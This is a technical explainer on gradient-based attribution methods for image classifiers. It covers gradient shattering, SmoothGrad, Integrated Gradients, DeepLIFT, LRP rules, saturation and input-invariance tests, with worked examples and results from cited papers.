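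Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs to a standard mean and spread, has a large effect in residual networks. The signal grows from layer to layer, so the rescaling makes each new layer's addition smaller relative to what the skip connection carries. Some designs also multiply the addition by a constant β, often between 0.1 and 0.3, and the correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L). This β is unrelated to the one in α1β0.

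| Network | Correlation | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | 0.056 | practically 0 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.96 | 0.7 |

The 10-layer values in the last two rows come from the exact products behind the theorem, because the short formula works only when β√L is well above 1. For β = 0.1 and 10 layers, the formula gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

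Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks given small photographs. The structure in the gradients quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks, but was still visible at 50 layers in residual networks with β = 0.1.

### Does the theorem explain noisy heatmaps?

The theorem on gradient shattering doesn't establish that shattering makes heatmaps noisy, although papers on attribution often give it as the reason. The theorem compares gradients at two different inputs to an untrained network, while a heatmap shows the derivatives for many pixels at one input to a trained network.

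The assumption about active neurons also describes two ordinary inputs rather than two nearly identical ones. If a small change to the picture leaves 90 per cent of the active neurons in each layer active, the same path count gives a correlation of 0.9^L, which is 0.35 for 10 layers and 0.005 for 50. If 99 per cent stay active, the correlation at 50 layers is still about 0.6. How unstable a gradient is under tiny changes therefore depends on how many neurons they switch on or off.

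Differences between pixels are harder to derive from the theorem. In a fully connected network with random weights, each path starts at only one pixel, so the derivatives for different pixels are uncorrelated even with a single layer, and the heatmap looks like noise at any depth. The theorem is more relevant to convolutional networks, because they apply the same weights to neighbouring patches, which therefore behave somewhat like two similar inputs. But this argument also assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training.

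In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured how rapidly gradient maps vary from pixel to pixel in convolutional networks trained on several image datasets. Depth had little effect. Skip connections changed the maps slightly, and batch normalisation made them considerably grainier. The researchers say that the result for skip connections still has to be reconciled with the earlier finding that these connections reduce gradient noise. The results may differ because this paper compared gradients between pixels, while the earlier one compared them between inputs. The trained networks were also small, with three to five layers in the main experiments.

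The activation function mattered more. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve. On pictures from ten everyday classes, the average frequency of the gradient map fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. They conclude that graininess in the map reflects the network's reliance on very fine variations in its input. But the smoother networks were less accurate when trained until they stopped improving.

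### How a derivative magnifies small ripples

A network's output can be almost smooth while its gradient is not. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain this by treating the network as a sum of waves. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so differentiation multiplies each wave by its own frequency. Fast ripples that barely affect the output can then dominate the gradient. For example, take

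f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 · sin(1000·(x₁ − x₂))

The output stays within 0.01 of x₁ + x₂ and equals 2 at the input (1, 1). Raising the inputs from 0 to 1 one at a time, in either order, gives contributions of about (1.01, 0.99). But the gradient and Input×Gradient at (1, 1) are both (11, −9). The ripple makes the scores about ten times too large in magnitude and gives x₂ the wrong sign.

### What averaging over noisy inputs removes

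SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, which suppresses the fast waves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes this average as the gradient of a smoothed version of the network f, whose value at each input is the average of f over noisy copies of that input.

On the rippled function, the result depends strongly on the standard deviation of the noise:

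| Noise added to each input | Average gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| none | (11, −9) |
| 0.001 | (4.7, −2.7) |
| 0.002 | (1.2, 0.8) |
| 0.01 | (1, 1) |

The score of x₂ changes sign between the second row and the third. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can also give contradictory results at different noise levels. They still prefer squared gradients because positive and negative values no longer cancel in the average, although squaring discards the sign. They also propose choosing the noise level by a rule, so that users don't pick the setting whose map looks right.

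In practice, people still choose the setting from experience, as Smilkov and colleagues did when they recommended a range. How much SmoothGrad helps also depends on the network. On the frequency scale of Mehrpanah and colleagues, it lowered the value from 0.390 to 0.286 for their small convolutional network, but only from 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet-50. It made almost no difference for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

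### Why averaging along a path often leaves the noise in place

Integrated Gradients (IG) also averages gradients, but only along the line from the baseline to the input. On the rippled function with baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ are equal everywhere on that line. The gradient is (11, −9) at every point, and so is the IG result. The scores still sum to 2 because their errors cancel.

With a black baseline, the path brightens the whole picture at once, so neighbouring pixels with similar values stay similar and IG hardly averages over differences between them. This fits the measurements of Mehrpanah and colleagues, who found a frequency of 0.396 for IG on the small convolutional network, slightly above the plain gradient's 0.390.

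Newer versions of IG try to suppress the noise at each step of the path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each step's change in output among the pixels, using weights that always sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the derivative for pixel i and τ is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, while a low one concentrates them on the pixels with the largest gradients. The scores still sum to the total change in output, but no weight can be negative. The two-input network from the first section has the gradient (3, −1) along the whole path to (1, 1). With τ = 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective on several networks, the scores are (1.87, 0.13) instead of the correct (3, −1). The feature that lowered the output gets a positive score.

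In their tests, the new method was much more stable than IG. On ResNet-101, small changes to the input shifted the map by at most 0.687 for IG and 0.000086 for the new method, about 8,000 times less. Some of this difference is probably due to the new method's smaller scores. On a measure that accounts for the size of the scores, the value fell from 30.3 to 1.07, an improvement by a factor of 28. The new method also placed its highest scores on the object more accurately than IG did. In tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, it performed about as well as the strongest existing method.

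In these experiments, the measured noise kept falling as τ increased. In the limit, every pixel gets the same score, so the heatmap is free of noise but useless. Myana and colleagues therefore warn that low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

### How LRP rules control the noise

LRP with the z rule is equivalent to Input×Gradient in ReLU networks under the conditions given earlier, so it has the same noise. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 10 from one input and −9 from another, the z rule assigns them relevances of 10 and −9. These sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 19. When this happens in many successive layers, the heatmap fills with large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel.

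The α1β0 rule assigns the same two inputs shares of 1 and 0. Its shares are never negative and always sum to 1, so it can't amplify anything. However, it loses the signs and depends only weakly on the class, as described in the previous section.

The γ rule lies between the two. It multiplies the positive amounts by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γ·zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

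For the neuron above, γ = 0.04 gives (7.4, −6.4), γ = 0.3 gives (3.25, −2.25) and γ = 1 gives (1.8, −0.8). As γ grows, the rule approaches α1β0.

Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, prove a limit on the amplification. In each layer, the sum of absolute scores grows by a factor of at most

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive input at any active neuron in the layer. For the example, c is 0.9, and with γ = 0 the limit is 19, exactly the growth found above. The factors for successive layers multiply, so a modest γ can remove a great deal of noise from a deep network.

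Reducing the noise in heatmaps can also remove the differences between classes. Maeß and colleagues tested VGG-16 and an 11-layer network for handwritten digits, with 100 images each. At γ = 0.005 the heatmaps were noisy but depended on the class. At γ = 0.3 they were clean but poor at separating classes. A score that combines stability with dependence on the class was highest at γ = 0.04 for both networks. When the researchers instead deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured the fall in the output, the best γ was 0.3 for VGG-16 and 0.07 for the digit network. There is no agreed best value. With SmoothGrad, adding more noise to the samples likewise made the maps more stable but less specific to a class.

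LRP scores can also be averaged over noisy or recoloured copies of an image, as Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) show in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. With m copies, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for both gradients and LRP. For gradients, the limit on how widely single scores can vary depends on the size of the network's weights. Under LRP's α1β0 rule, however, every score lies between 0 and 1 whatever the weights and depth, provided the output starts with a relevance of 1.

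By their formula, 185 copies are enough to bring a pixel's average within 0.1 of its true mean with 95 per cent probability. This guarantee is weak for a picture with 50,000 pixels, because their scores average 0.00002, far below 0.1. For α2β1 in a ten-layer network, the limit on the range is about 786,000, so the formula guarantees practically nothing. These are worst-case limits, and real averages may converge much faster.

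The result helps to explain why α1β0 maps are so stable. But Binder and colleagues also use it to explain why LRP maps change little when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, a behaviour that Sixt and colleagues counted as a failure.

### Kohlbrenner and colleagues' localisation test

Composite LRP is meant to avoid both problems by using the z or ε rule only in the layers near the output. For years, people judged the results by eye. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the relevance fell on the object.

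The researchers tested LRP with two networks and two sets of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They applied it to VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one labelled class each, and to CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, many of which show several classes. They ran LRP for each labelled class, whether or not the network had predicted it.

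The test makes sense only if the networks rely on the objects. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the rest of the picture with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the score of its class more than covering the rest did, especially when the object was small.

They then divided the positive relevance inside the box by the positive relevance in the whole image. Large boxes contain a lot of relevance by chance, so they divided the result by the fraction of the image that the box covers. A uniform map scores 1, and a map that places 30 per cent of its positive relevance in a box covering 10 per cent of the image scores 3.

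| Method | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite with α2β1 | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Composite with α1β0, flat rule at the input | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| α2β1 throughout | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| α1β0 throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 1.591 |
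| z throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four composites beat every other method on both networks, though on VGG-16 the two that use α1β0 only narrowly beat α2β1 alone. The best composite's advantage was clearest for small objects. When the bounding box covered at most a quarter of an ImageNet image, the best composite placed 40 per cent of the positive relevance inside it, compared with 24 per cent for the z rule and 13 per cent for a uniform map.

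The z rule beat α1β0 on CaffeNet but came last among the real methods on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor result to gradient shattering, because by their count VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet 13. Depth may well be the cause, but the two networks were also tested on different photographs. The boxes cover 55 per cent of the average ImageNet picture and 32 per cent of the average Pascal picture. An object that fills half the image can't score above 2, so the two networks' scores aren't directly comparable.

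The change in ranking could also come from the difference in datasets. Unlike most ImageNet pictures, Pascal pictures often contain several classes, and α1β0 is penalised for highlighting all of them. Comparing networks of different depths on the same pictures would be a cleaner test of depth.

The measure also ignores negative relevance, so it can't show whether a method has the signs right. It doesn't measure noise directly either, so a speckled map would get a high score if all its speckles fell on the object.

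### Does the noise belong to the method or to the model?

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise comes from real features of the model or from the limits of the method. There is evidence for both explanations.

The case for the model is that the same method gives clean maps for some networks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares gradient maps of ResNet-50 after ordinary training and after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. Ordinary training gives noisy maps, and adversarial training gives sparse ones. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the worst small change raises the training loss by approximately

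ε · (|∂loss/∂x₁| + |∂loss/∂x₂| + …)

Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, which tends to push many of them towards zero. Since the architecture and the attribution method stay the same, the difference in the maps must come from what the network has learned.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) attributes the noise to on-off switches in the backward pass. A ReLU passes the whole gradient if its input is slightly above zero and none of it if the input is slightly below. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest value, even if another was almost as large. The paper replaces these hard choices with gradual ones during the backward pass only, which changes the attribution maps but not the network's predictions. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, this improved results in 46 of 60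 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation.

Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the gradual switch as the neuron's average state over nearby inputs. Their method is therefore another form of smoothing and faces the same objection as SmoothGrad, that a clean map may hide real irregularity in the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the gradients of the network and its smoothed version the "explanation gap". They warn that two networks that behave differently could have the same smooth map.

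Results from Myana and colleagues suggest that smoothing can remove useful information. They restored the pixels of an image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. SmoothGrad ranked last of six methods on all six networks in their main comparison, although its maps were less noisy than IG's. The test may be unfair to SmoothGrad, which computes sensitivities, because restoring pixels tests contributions.

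The best reply to the objection is that the explanation gap is zero for the gradient by definition, so using it to judge methods assumes that the gradient is the right explanation. That assumption is reasonable for sensitivities. The ripple in the rippled function is part of the model, but differentiation multiplies it by 1,000. The measure would therefore count (11, −9) as perfectly faithful and (1, 1) as unfaithful, even though the actual contributions are (1.01, 0.99).

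Which attribution map to use depends on the size of the input changes that matter. Checking whether an attacker could alter a prediction with invisible changes to the pixels requires the raw gradient, including its noise. To find out what a visible patch of the image contributed, an analyst needs a method that averages over much larger changes, and should repeat the calculation at several noise levels to see whether the signs stay the same.

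## What happens when the gradient is flat although the feature matters?

A shattered gradient is erratic, while a saturated gradient is close to zero. Saturation occurs where the output has levelled off, so that a feature has already had its effect and a small change to it makes no further difference. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

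The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole increase of 1 between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient and Input×Gradient both give x a score of 0. SmoothGrad does too, unless its noise is large enough to move some samples below x = 1.

LRP with the z rule also gives x a score of 0. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs zero, so the network's output of 1 comes entirely from the constant, which receives all the relevance.

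Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the right answer because it averages the gradient over the whole line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

### The first sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned this example into an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The name is confusing because the gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense but violates the axiom. IG satisfies it because its scores sum to the change in output (completeness) and unchanged features score zero, so the score of the one changed feature equals the whole change in output.

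The axiom is a weak requirement. A score of −7 for x would satisfy it in the example above. It also doesn't apply when several features differ from the baseline, as they do in almost any photograph. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a two-input case:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is zero. Setting either input to 0 still leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time also assigns zero to both inputs. With baseline (0, 0), IG gives each input ½. Completeness rules out assigning zero to both inputs here, but Sensitivity(a) does not.

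### How DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with differences

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, works with differences from a reference input, and its Rescale rule handles activation functions. If a neuron's total before activation changes by Δz between the reference and the input, and its output changes by Δy, the rule uses the multiplier

m = Δy / Δz

in place of the derivative. For the linear steps between activation functions, the multiplier is simply the weight. On the one-input example, with reference 0, the calculation is:

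| Step | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 2 | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 | (−1)/(−2) = ½ |
| f = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the multipliers is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1. Ordinary backpropagation would have a 0 in the middle row. When Δz is very small, DeepLIFT uses the derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

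The same rule removes sudden jumps in the scores. For the neuron ReLU(x − 10), the Input×Gradient score jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes 10, although the output hardly changes. The Rescale score equals the output, so it rises smoothly from zero.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, far fewer than Integrated Gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function with different internal steps.

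### Why the flat part of the path can dominate Integrated Gradients

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the flat part of IG's path often matters more than the part where the output is still rising. The usual explanation of IG's success is that it captures the gradients in the rising part. They tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs by splitting each path at the point where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise and computing the scores for the two parts separately.

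| Network | Split point (0 = baseline, 1 = image) | Size of late scores relative to early ones | Similarity of early scores to full IG | Similarity of late scores to full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the late scores sum to only a tenth of the change in output. They can still be large individually, because a flat output along the path means only that

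Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ 0

The derivative is zero in the one-input example, but with thousands of pixels, the derivatives can be far from zero as long as their effects cancel.

Large late scores aren't necessarily wrong. Suppose we add two terms to the two-input function:

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(x₁ − ½) − 4·ReLU(x₂ − ½)

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output reaches 1 halfway and then stays there. The first half contributes (½, ½) to the scores and the second half (2, −2), so IG gives (2.5, −1.5). Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two orders gives the same result. The second-half scores reflect real, opposing effects of the two inputs, and dropping them would hide those effects. On the rippled function in the previous section, by contrast, large cancelling scores were an artefact.

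The size of the late scores therefore doesn't show whether the late gradients are noisier, but Miglani and colleagues also tested the quality of the scores. They removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early scores alone, 0.249 with full IG and 0.157 with the late scores alone. The early scores also changed least under small disturbances of the image. Both results held for all three networks, so the late gradients probably contain more noise than the early ones.

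Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path and, if it has a long flat stretch, comparing IG over the whole path with IG over the early part alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports that gradients are good where the logit changes and poor where it is flat. In its example, the gradient just 2 per cent of the way from the baseline gives an excellent map, though that is a judgement by eye.

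If we explain the probability instead of the logit and ignore the other classes' logits, softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's logit by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so IG gives much less weight to the parts of its path where the network is already certain. The same factor makes saturation worse for the plain gradient, which uses only the endpoint of the path.

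### What newer paths and weightings change

Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, so researchers can try other paths. They can also keep the straight line and weight its parts differently. The method of Myana and colleagues divides up the change in output at each step, so a step with no change adds nothing to any score. It gives (½, ½) on g. The method removes noise from flat stretches, but it also removes the real conflict between the inputs.

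*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages IG over baselines spread along the line from the original baseline to the input. With evenly spread baselines, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by the fraction of the line that lies between the original baseline and that point. The gradients nearest the input therefore count most, although that is where Miglani and colleagues found the flat stretches. In the one-input example, the score falls from 1 to ¼, and the scores no longer sum to f(x) − f(x′).

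Kamalov and colleagues prove that their method cuts the variance of the scores to a third if the gradient noise is uncorrelated along the path. The typical error then falls to 58 per cent of its former size. But the score of a linear function falls by half, so the error grows relative to the score. In the one-input example, the relative error would more than double.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use a different path, which starts from the image and moves towards an input for which the network considers all classes equally likely. They plan the steps by how much the predicted probabilities should change, so that long stretches with a constant prediction take up less of the path. On five of six networks, FRInGe beat ten existing methods on an insertion test that measures whether the sizes of the scores match changes in confidence. A method that gradually sharpens a blurred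 image did better on the standard insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also blur the image. Under small disturbances, FRInGe was more stable than IG on only two of the six networks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that adds the broad structure of the image first and the fine detail later. The method targets erratic gradients more than flat ones. They prove that the path keeps as much of the image as possible at each level of complexity, but caution that this doesn't make the scores faithful to the network.

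Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for the path along which the output goes up and down as little as possible. They trained a small classifier on two interlocking half-moons of points. Its output was nearly constant except at the boundary, yet IG gave very different scores to points on the same plateau, with large positive and negative scores cancelling. Their own method gave similar scores across the plateau. They also propose a new axiom:

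|R₁| + |R₂| + … = |f(x) − f(x′)|

Together with completeness, this axiom forbids scores of opposite signs. It can't be a general requirement, because the linear function 3x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (3, −1) everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the scores (3, −1). Their absolute values sum to 4, while the output changes by 2. This example also contradicts Salek and Enguehard's theorem that their path always satisfies the axiom.

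A single path can also make the scores depend on irrelevant features of the function far from the input. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a small bump around a two-dimensional function and found that IG's scores at a distant point changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline. Their method replaces each point on the path with a distribution of inputs that narrows towards the image, and it attributes changes in the average output. This weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. On 1,000 photographs and two networks, the method came first or second on every measure, with the largest lead on measures that use the sign. Each explanation requires 500 sampled inputs (50 steps with 10 samples each).

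Some features have a zero derivative along the entire straight path. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), x₁ is always smaller, so IG gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each input ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. *IG2* (2024) discusses a similar case with the maximum of two inputs. Its method gives the smaller input a nonzero score, but it changes the baseline as well as the path, so what the scores explain also changes.

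*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a network whose ReLU is off along the whole path, so IG returns only zeros. The output is 0 at both ends of the path, so there is no change to attribute, although the paper treats this result as a failure.

### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by changing the network. As mentioned earlier, the output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input. This remains true with ordinary max or average pooling, so for any positive number α:

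f(αx) = α·f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average equals its value at the input. Input×Gradient then equals IG with a zero baseline and needs only one gradient computation. The logit can't level off on this line, because it grows in proportion to α. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) levels off only because it has biases.

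Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases. The table gives each version's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is true for VGG-16 but not for the ResNet-50 variant, whose error rate rose from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent, about a fifth more errors. In return, the average relative difference between Input×Gradient and IG fell from 79–98 per cent to at most 1.2 per cent. The networks also became insensitive to contrast, because dimming an image scales all the logits equally and leaves their order unchanged.

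Removing the biases from a network already in use would change its predictions, so this approach suits new networks better than existing ones. It also applies to the logit but not to the softmax probability, which does not scale with the input.

It also does not prevent every kind of flatness. The maximum of two non-negative inputs, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has no bias term, but at (3, 1) its derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, so x₂ gets no credit even though it would produce an output of 1 by itself. The shortcut also works only with a baseline of zero, so zero-valued features still get no credit.

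## What should a feature whose value is zero receive?

Input×Gradient is "ignorant to zero input" because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. Integrated Gradients (IG) multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which equals xᵢ when the baseline is zero, and DeepLIFT has the same factor when its reference is zero. LRP with the z, ε, γ or α1β0 rule shares relevance in proportion to zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, which is zero for every neuron j that the feature feeds if xᵢ is zero.

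Whether LRP always assigns zero attribution to zero-valued features depends only on the rule in the lowest layer. Composite LRP therefore has this problem unless it uses the flat rule in that layer. IG has it only when the baseline is zero, which is why the 2022 summary table lists IG as passing.

Mamalakis and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a network that has perfectly learned a sum of cosines:

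f(x) = cos(x₁) + cos(x₂) + … + cos(x_d)

At the origin, every term is 1 and the output is d, but Input×Gradient scores every feature 0. They conclude that such a method hides each feature's contribution of 1.

The example is ambiguous because the same function can also be written as (cos(x₁) + 5) + (cos(x₂) − 5) + …, which makes the first feature seem to contribute 6 and the second −4. A contribution of 1 only makes sense relative to some reference. IG gives each feature a score of 1 if the baseline is π/2 everywhere, where the cosine is zero, and 2 if the baseline is π everywhere. With a zero baseline, the input and the baseline are the same point, so IG gives each feature 0 and the scores correctly sum to the change in output.

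### Shifting the inputs of the example network

A value is often zero only because of the choice of units. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to its output for every degree Celsius. When the temperature is 0 °C, Input×Gradient gives it a score of 0. If someone converts the data to kelvins and adjusts the model's constant term to match, the prediction stays the same, but the temperature's score becomes 0.5 × 273.15, or about 137.

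The two-input network shows what such a change does to other methods. Subtract 1 from both inputs and add biases to make up for it:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2)

h₂ = ReLU(2·x₂ + 2)

f = 3·h₁ − 2·h₂

The old input (1, 1) is now (0, 0). Both hidden neurons and the output still have the value 2. The same trick works for any network and any constant shift m if we subtract the sum of wᵢmᵢ from the bias of each neuron in the first layer.

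| Method | Original input (1, 1) | Shifted input (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Input×Gradient | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) in both cases | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| IG, baseline moved from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, z rule | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, z rule above, flat rule in the lowest layer | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Under the z rule, the output neuron still sends 6 to h₁ and −4 to h₂. But the total of h₁ is now 0 + 0 + 2, where the 2 is its bias, so the bias absorbs all 6. The bias of h₂ likewise absorbs the −4. The relevance still sums to 2, but none of it reaches the features. Leaving the biases out of the denominator doesn't help, because the shares are then 0/0.

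Biases absorb some relevance in most networks. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that LRP conserves relevance except for what the biases and the stabilising term absorb, and *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) suggests training with zero biases when conservation has to be exact. A network without biases can't be shifted in this way, because the shifted version needs them.

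Software packages disagree on how to count a bias. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen, 2023) compares innsight and innvestigate on a single neuron with input 1, weight 1 and bias −0.25, which outputs 0.75. Under the α1β0 rule, innsight gives the input a score of 0.75 because it excludes the negative bias from the positive contributions. innvestigate gives the input a score of 1, probably because it includes the bias with them.

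The flat rule passes the shift test because it ignores the input values. It splits the 6 from h₁ equally between the two features and gives the −4 from h₂ to x₂, the only input to h₂. The result is correct at (1, 1) only because the two inputs are equal. At (2, 1) in the original encoding, the correct contributions are (6, −1), but the flat rule gives (4.5, 0.5), which has the wrong sign for x₂. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend it only for those who want a coarse picture.

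### Input invariance and the digit experiments

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) introduced the shift test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* and turned it into an axiom called input invariance. Under this axiom, if a transformation of the input doesn't change the network's behaviour, it shouldn't change the attributions either.

They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black background) to 1 (white ink). They then made a second network, for the same images with pixel values from −1 to 0, by changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent and gave the same output for every image.

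The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. Input×Gradient, LRP and IG with a zero baseline did not, because fully white ink has the value 0 in the second encoding and these three methods give it a score of zero. IG did give identical heatmaps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second. PatternAttribution also gave identical heatmaps, because it estimates its directions from how the data vary, which a constant shift doesn't affect. Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, didn't change which methods gave identical heatmaps.

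Kindermans and colleagues then tested a shift that differs from pixel to pixel by adding the same checkerboard pattern to every image and again correcting the biases. The pattern showed up in the heatmaps of every method they tested this way except PatternAttribution. The lowest-value baseline no longer helped IG, because it is a uniform image and can't match a shift that varies across the picture.

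An attacker can even choose the heatmap in advance. To make Input×Gradient return the score sᵢ for each pixel of a particular image, the attacker shifts that pixel by

mᵢ = sᵢ / gᵢ − xᵢ

where gᵢ is the derivative, which must not be zero. The shifted pixel is sᵢ/gᵢ, and multiplying it by gᵢ gives sᵢ. In this way, the researchers planted a hand-drawn cat in the explanation of a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the heatmaps of LRP and of IG with either baseline.

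The same recipe works on the two-input network. Suppose an attacker wants the scores (−1, 3) instead of (3, −1). Shifting the inputs by (−4/3, −4) turns (1, 1) into (−1/3, −3). With the corrected biases, the output is still 2, and Input×Gradient now gives (−1, 3). These scores also sum to 2, so checking completeness would not reveal the manipulation.

The attack requires control over the preprocessing and the biases, which few outsiders have. Accidental shifts are more likely. For example, a common preprocessing step subtracts the average training image from every picture, which shifts pixels by different amounts. Kindermans and colleagues add that anyone would notice a cat in a heatmap, but that a similar distortion could easily go unnoticed in a model for sound or text.

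### The same test on circular and square frames

Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the test on their frames task because earth scientists routinely change units and scaling. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases. The correct heatmap stayed the same, with a blank image of −1s as the baseline.

| Method | Digits | Frames |
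|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | same | similar |
| PatternAttribution | same | similar |
| Input×Gradient | changed | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | changed |
| LRP, z rule | changed | changed |
| LRP, α1β0 and composite | not tested | changed |
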